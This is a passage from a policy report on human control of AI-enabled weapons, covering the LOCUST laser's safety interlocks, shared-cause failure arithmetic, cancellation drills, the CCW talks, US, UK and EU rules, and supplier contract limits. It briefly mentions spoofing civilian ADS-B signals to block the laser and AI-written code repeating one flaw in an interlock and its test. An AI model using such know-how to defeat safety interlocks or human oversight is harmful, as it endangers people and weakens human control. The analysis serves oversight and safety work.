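On 7 and 8 March 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, the FAA and about six other agencies tested the Army's version of the LOCUST laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The fullest public account is DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), which relies largely on the task force's deputy director, Colonel Scott McLellan.

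Testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground to see how it would affect an airliner. A task force spokesperson said that up to eight seconds of exposure at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to test the shut-off. The system blocked firing when it detected ADS-B, a radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their position.

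The most persuasive result was unplanned, which makes it better evidence than a rehearsed demonstration. The laser was tracking a simulated target, without firing, when it shut down. Testers later worked out that it had detected an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far beyond its range but within one degree of its line of aim.

The testers did not know at first why the laser had stopped, and a crew under attack might have no time to find out. The laser had also shut down to protect an aircraft it could not have harmed. At a distance of 100 km, one degree covers a width of about 1.7 km, so distant traffic near a busy airport could block many justified shots.

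The intact fuselage in the damage test is weak evidence about whether the laser could harm cockpit windows, engines or pilots' eyes. The FAA's concerns included effects on aircrews, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*, but the agencies have not released the results. Westman says the beam spreads beyond its focus and loses about nine-tenths of its intensity within a few hundred metres. This would protect an airliner high above the target better than a helicopter just behind it, but a beam too weak to burn metal can still injure eyes.

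### What the FAA concluded

On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser had proper safety controls and did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". According to Demirjian, the statement did not make clear whether the beam itself was harmless to aircraft or safety depended on how crews used it. An unnamed FAA official said the risk would be minimal even if the beam hit an aeroplane.

Demirjian reports that AeroVironment conducted the demonstration itself, although the FAA had wanted to run its own tests. The task force declined to release the resulting safety agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that Democratic senators wanted detailed answers before they could be sure the lasers were safe.

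The tests and the FAA's assessment are reasonable evidence that the laser is unlikely to bring down an airliner, but they do not cover mistaken shots at a balloon or another agency's drone. According to C4ISRNET, the agreement does not appear to settle who has the final say on a shot when the agencies' powers overlap.

### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that 30% of each check's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that feeds both. Then:

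Share of errors missed = 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

A third check with the same weakness would lower this only to about 3.0%, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Reducing the shared failures from 30% to 15% would lower the figure for two checks to 2.2%. Designers can therefore gain more by making the checks differ than by adding more of them.

LOCUST's shut-off and its command system may share a weakness, since both use signals broadcast by aircraft. On the day of the agreement, the FAA told pilots within five nautical miles of the border to use ADS-B or "be impacted" by counter-drone technology (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on anti-drone laser system near Mexico*). This suggests the safeguards work less well for an aircraft whose transmitter is off or broken. Radar may still detect the aircraft, but the system or its crew must then recognise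 it.

An attacker could also try to fake a civilian signal to stop the laser from firing. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors and cyber attacks among the causes of failure. Any of these could defeat several safeguards at once.

### Testing outside the expected conditions

A safeguard can pass every test and still fail in a situation its designers did not foresee. The Department of Defense directive calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and for further tests after changes to the weapon. Tests of a counter-drone laser could include a balloon drifting among drones, a friendly drone missing from the flight list, a small plane without a transmitter, and a command link that fails during an attack. Testers should count both the justified shots that the interlocks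 block and the wrong shots that the interlocks allow.

In September 2026 the Army awarded a $468.8 million contract for a newer version of LOCUST with a power of 20 to more than 35 kilowatts. It uses AI to detect, track and prioritise targets, according to SlashGear's *The U.S. Army Just Acquired Its First High-Energy Laser System*. A laser with 75% more power might damage an aircraft that the March version left intact. Software that ranks targets can also influence what the operator shoots first, so testers need to examine its rankings as well as the beam.

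Trevithick (2026) reports in *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate* that by November the military had stationed a LOCUST laser at President Trump's estate in Florida. The estate is near an international airport, so the shut-off has to handle far more air traffic than it would over a desert. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon also issued a memo that month meant to reform its lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. Faster approval could leave less time for unusual tests.

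AI-written software could introduce another shared cause of failure, because a model that writes both an interlock and its test can build the same misunderstanding into each. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

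### Event logs and cancellation drills

An event log should record what each sensor detected, which checks allowed or blocked a shot, what the operator saw, and when each person acknowledged a stop. This record can help engineers find the cause of a mistake before another happens. If the White Sands testers had seen such a record on screen, they might have understood the shutdown at once. Logs can also reveal near misses. If interlocks start blocking more shots at friendly aircraft, the crew may be choosing targets badly, even though nobody has been hurt.

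A cancellation drill tests whether people can call off a response. Organisers send a mock alert, cancel it, and time how long everyone, including the dispatcher and the officers, takes to stand down. They can make the drill more realistic by having one recipient miss the cancellation or forward a screenshot before it arrives. Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill, so organisers should keep mock alerts off the live system. They should also make sure that officers taking part are unarmed.

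There is little direct evidence that these measures prevent harm in civilian emergencies. The White Sands tests provide evidence about only one interlock, in a controlled setting. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the border laser had destroyed 11 drones by early September. Even if all 11 were hostile, the true rate of mistaken shots could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

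No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether cancellation drills reduce armed responses to false alerts. The twice-yearly training that the inspector general recommended after Kenwood may help staff remember the procedure, but it is too infrequent to show that cancellations work reliably. A district would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of cancellations fail, which would take almost 30 years at two drills a year. A district with 60 schools could do it in one year if each school ran its own drill.

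## Laws and rules on human control

A school district or an army can skip cancellation drills and interlocks unless a rule requires them. The main international talks on such rules concern autonomous weapons in armed conflict. When police use force in peacetime, human rights law and national law apply instead, and most of those rules were written for human officers. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons but does not specify what police may do with them.

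### The human rights argument

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would violate human rights in peacetime as well as in war. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty that also covers policing.

It argues mainly from the right to life. Police may use force only when necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A machine would have to judge from someone's voice, face and behaviour whether they were dangerous, and try to calm them before firing. People may also act differently in front of a robot, and it could mistake their fear for a threat.

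Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons could not reliably tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, would violate human dignity by reducing people to data, and could discriminate against some groups. It adds that developing these weapons would probably require mass surveillance, and that their victims might be unable to hold anyone responsible.

One reply is that police officers also misjudge people. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but says that people can understand the value of a life and face the consequences of taking one. A machine, like a remote operator, could risk waiting before it fired. If it killed fewer innocent people as a result, the argument from the right to life would be weaker. There is no evidence on whether it would, because no police force is known to use such a weapon against people.

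Another reply is that the technology may improve. Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a person can, but AI has proved many similar predictions wrong. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy, though a hostage may care more about being rescued than about who or what carries out the rescue. The surveillance objection is the weakest, since a weapon that attacks only drones needs no data about people.

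The UN Human Rights Committee has recommended that states not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless they can show that doing so respects the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapons, which is reasonable as long as nobody has tested them in police work.

The military talks are still relevant to policing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people in war could end up in law enforcement, where their use would probably violate human rights law.

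### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers and has 128 member states. A group of government experts spent three years on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons and adopted it on the night of 4 September 2026.

The text defines these weapons by what they can do, not by what their makers intended. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon counts if people give it a class of targets and it selects which to attack. It may not count if people have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular military formation. The drone sent to Zaporizhzhia shows how hard it could be to apply this distinction. Propane tanks are a class of target, but Russia could argue that the tanks at one petrol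 station are a specific group.

The text also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control". Israel welcomed the change because the old wording could imply that a person had to control the weapon continuously, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds a weapon may need. Portugal objected that control must be human. Greece accepted the new wording because the text made clear that people would exercise control.

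A draft discussed that week listed four practical measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon.
- Operators would limit its targets, area, operating time and number of attacks.
- Only a person could change its targets or mission.
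- Someone would be able to deactivate it.

Governments disagreed about whether such measures should be compulsory. Canada said the measures should depend on the context, while Bangladesh warned that phrases like "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. The Red Cross called the measures a minimum.

They also disagreed about whether people must be able to act on their judgement throughout an attack. Singapore said this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The Red Cross answered the broader worry about constant supervision by saying that the law requires control only over a weapon's effects, not over the weapon itself, and that users can achieve this partly by limiting where and when the weapon operates. This compromise is sensible for a remote military site but much less useful in a school.

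The final text is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The experts removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. They also removed references to predictability and reliability, a serious loss for weapons that nobody can correct after launch.

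### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters.

The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. They are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

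The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. The same rule will apply in 2028. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, points out that a majority of members can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. That would start negotiations but would not make opponents agree to the result.

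Supporters could also move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states there backed a call for negotiations. But a treaty made that way might not include the countries with the most advanced weapons. The United States and Russia, for example, never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

### Whether new rules are needed

The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and about 100 states want binding rules because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when. Existing law sets no specific limits on such weapons. Supporters of new rules also warn that it may be unclear who is responsible for a strike, because the law places duties on people and states, not machines. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way.

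The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The limit would rule out attacks by these weapons on objects such as a civilian bus, which may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus could strike after the soldiers have left.

The United States argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters, that commanders remain accountable, and that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the US position, adds that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering weapon in a city. Russia said at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of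 the High Contracting Parties* that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that each state should choose its own forms of control, and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law.

The American objection to a single standard of supervision is reasonable, but it does not apply to the ICRC's proposals, which limit what a weapon may attack rather than how closely someone must watch it. The argument about enemies is stronger, because a treaty that Russia had not joined would not have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia, and deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal unless the station has become a military target. New rules would help most with governments that want to obey the law but disagree about what it requires.

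### American and British policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires legal reviews but does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

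What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, such a flexible standard can become a formality. The analysis cites reports that Israeli officers using Lavender, a system that suggested people to target in Gaza, often spent only 20 seconds on each suggestion, although about 10% were wrong. The directive does not apply to Israel, but an American commander could not tell from its wording whether 20 seconds was enough.

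President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update, due by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. This is relevant when command is divided, but it does not specify how much a person must understand before approving an attack.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision to the Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets, approved in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The report and the reply can both be true, because the Pentagon was describing its current systems.

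Congress is considering a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. If the requirement only identifies whom to blame, it could create a "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. It would be more useful if it also guaranteed commanders and operators enough information and time to prevent mistakes.

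British defence officials are also considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be a reason to automate some defences, but British mistakes would be just as harmful even if an enemy didn't care about mistakes. Dropping the requirement would also be hard to reconcile with the minister's 2013 promise that weapons would always be under human control.

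### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many civilian systems that the weapons talks do not cover. People who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The law lists the high-risk uses, which include many in policing, border control and education.

Nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, the agencies most likely to use force after a false match.

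The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first.

In an urgent case, police can start using facial recognition immediately and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. This requirement may discourage routine misuse, but it cannot prevent an armed stop minutes after a false match. Having a second person check the face first could prevent such a stop.

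The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not regulate an army's autonomous weapons. Its ban on live face recognition has applied since February 2025, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including the two-person check, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

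### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Companies can also restrict what governments do with their products. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract with the Defense Department to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department insisted on terms allowing "any lawful use". It then made an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute's analysis.

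The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Small Wars Journal describes a narrower condition for ending contracts, a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy, and says waivers can last no more than a year. The memorandum also prohibits unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic had sought a contractual ban that did not depend on what the law allowed.

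The government has a good argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Soldiers could also die if a supplier switched off a system during battle. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify AI that US forces depend on without prior approval.

A supplier may know about a weakness that the army is unaware of, as some people in the Patriot programme did in 2003. If its engineers discover that a model is misidentifying targets, the error could continue while they wait for approval to correct it. The government could reduce this risk by naming an official who can approve an emergency shutdown at any hour.

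Contract limits are a weak substitute for law. They bind only one supplier, the two sides can renegotiate them in private, and the government can buy from someone else. However, they can set specific limits when the law does not.

### Would these rules have applied to Kenwood or El Paso?

| Rule | Kenwood | El Paso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights standards on police force | Yes, when officers drew their guns | Barely, since the officers were not firing at a person |
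| A future agreement under the CCW | No, since there was no armed conflict or autonomous weapon | No, for the same reasons |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, since it covers the Defense Department | Perhaps to the military's laser, but border officers fired it |
| EU AI Act, if Maryland and Texas were in Europe | Probably not, since the software looked for guns and not faces | Probably not, since tracking drones is not a listed high-risk use |
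| Limits like those Anthropic wanted | No, since people decided to send police | No, since people chose the target |

It is debatable whether the Omnilert software used at Kenwood would count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant to dispatch the emergency services, so software that called the police directly might qualify, but this software only alerted staff.

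Even where a rule requiring human judgement applied, it might not have helped, since the officers at El Paso used human judgement and still apparently fired at a party balloon. A rule about who had the final say would have been more useful, and the unpublished November agreement between US departments may contain one.

The AI Act's two-person check would have been more useful at Kenwood if lawmakers had extended it to gun alerts and made it binding on dispatchers. Dispatchers would then have waited for a confirmation that never came, so the missed cancellation would not have led to an armed response. The rule would delay the response to a real gun by however long two people took to confirm it, and it would need an exception for callers who had seen a gun themselves. Like the dispatch check the students' lawyers propose, it would work only if the dispatcher knew the report came from a camera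 alert.
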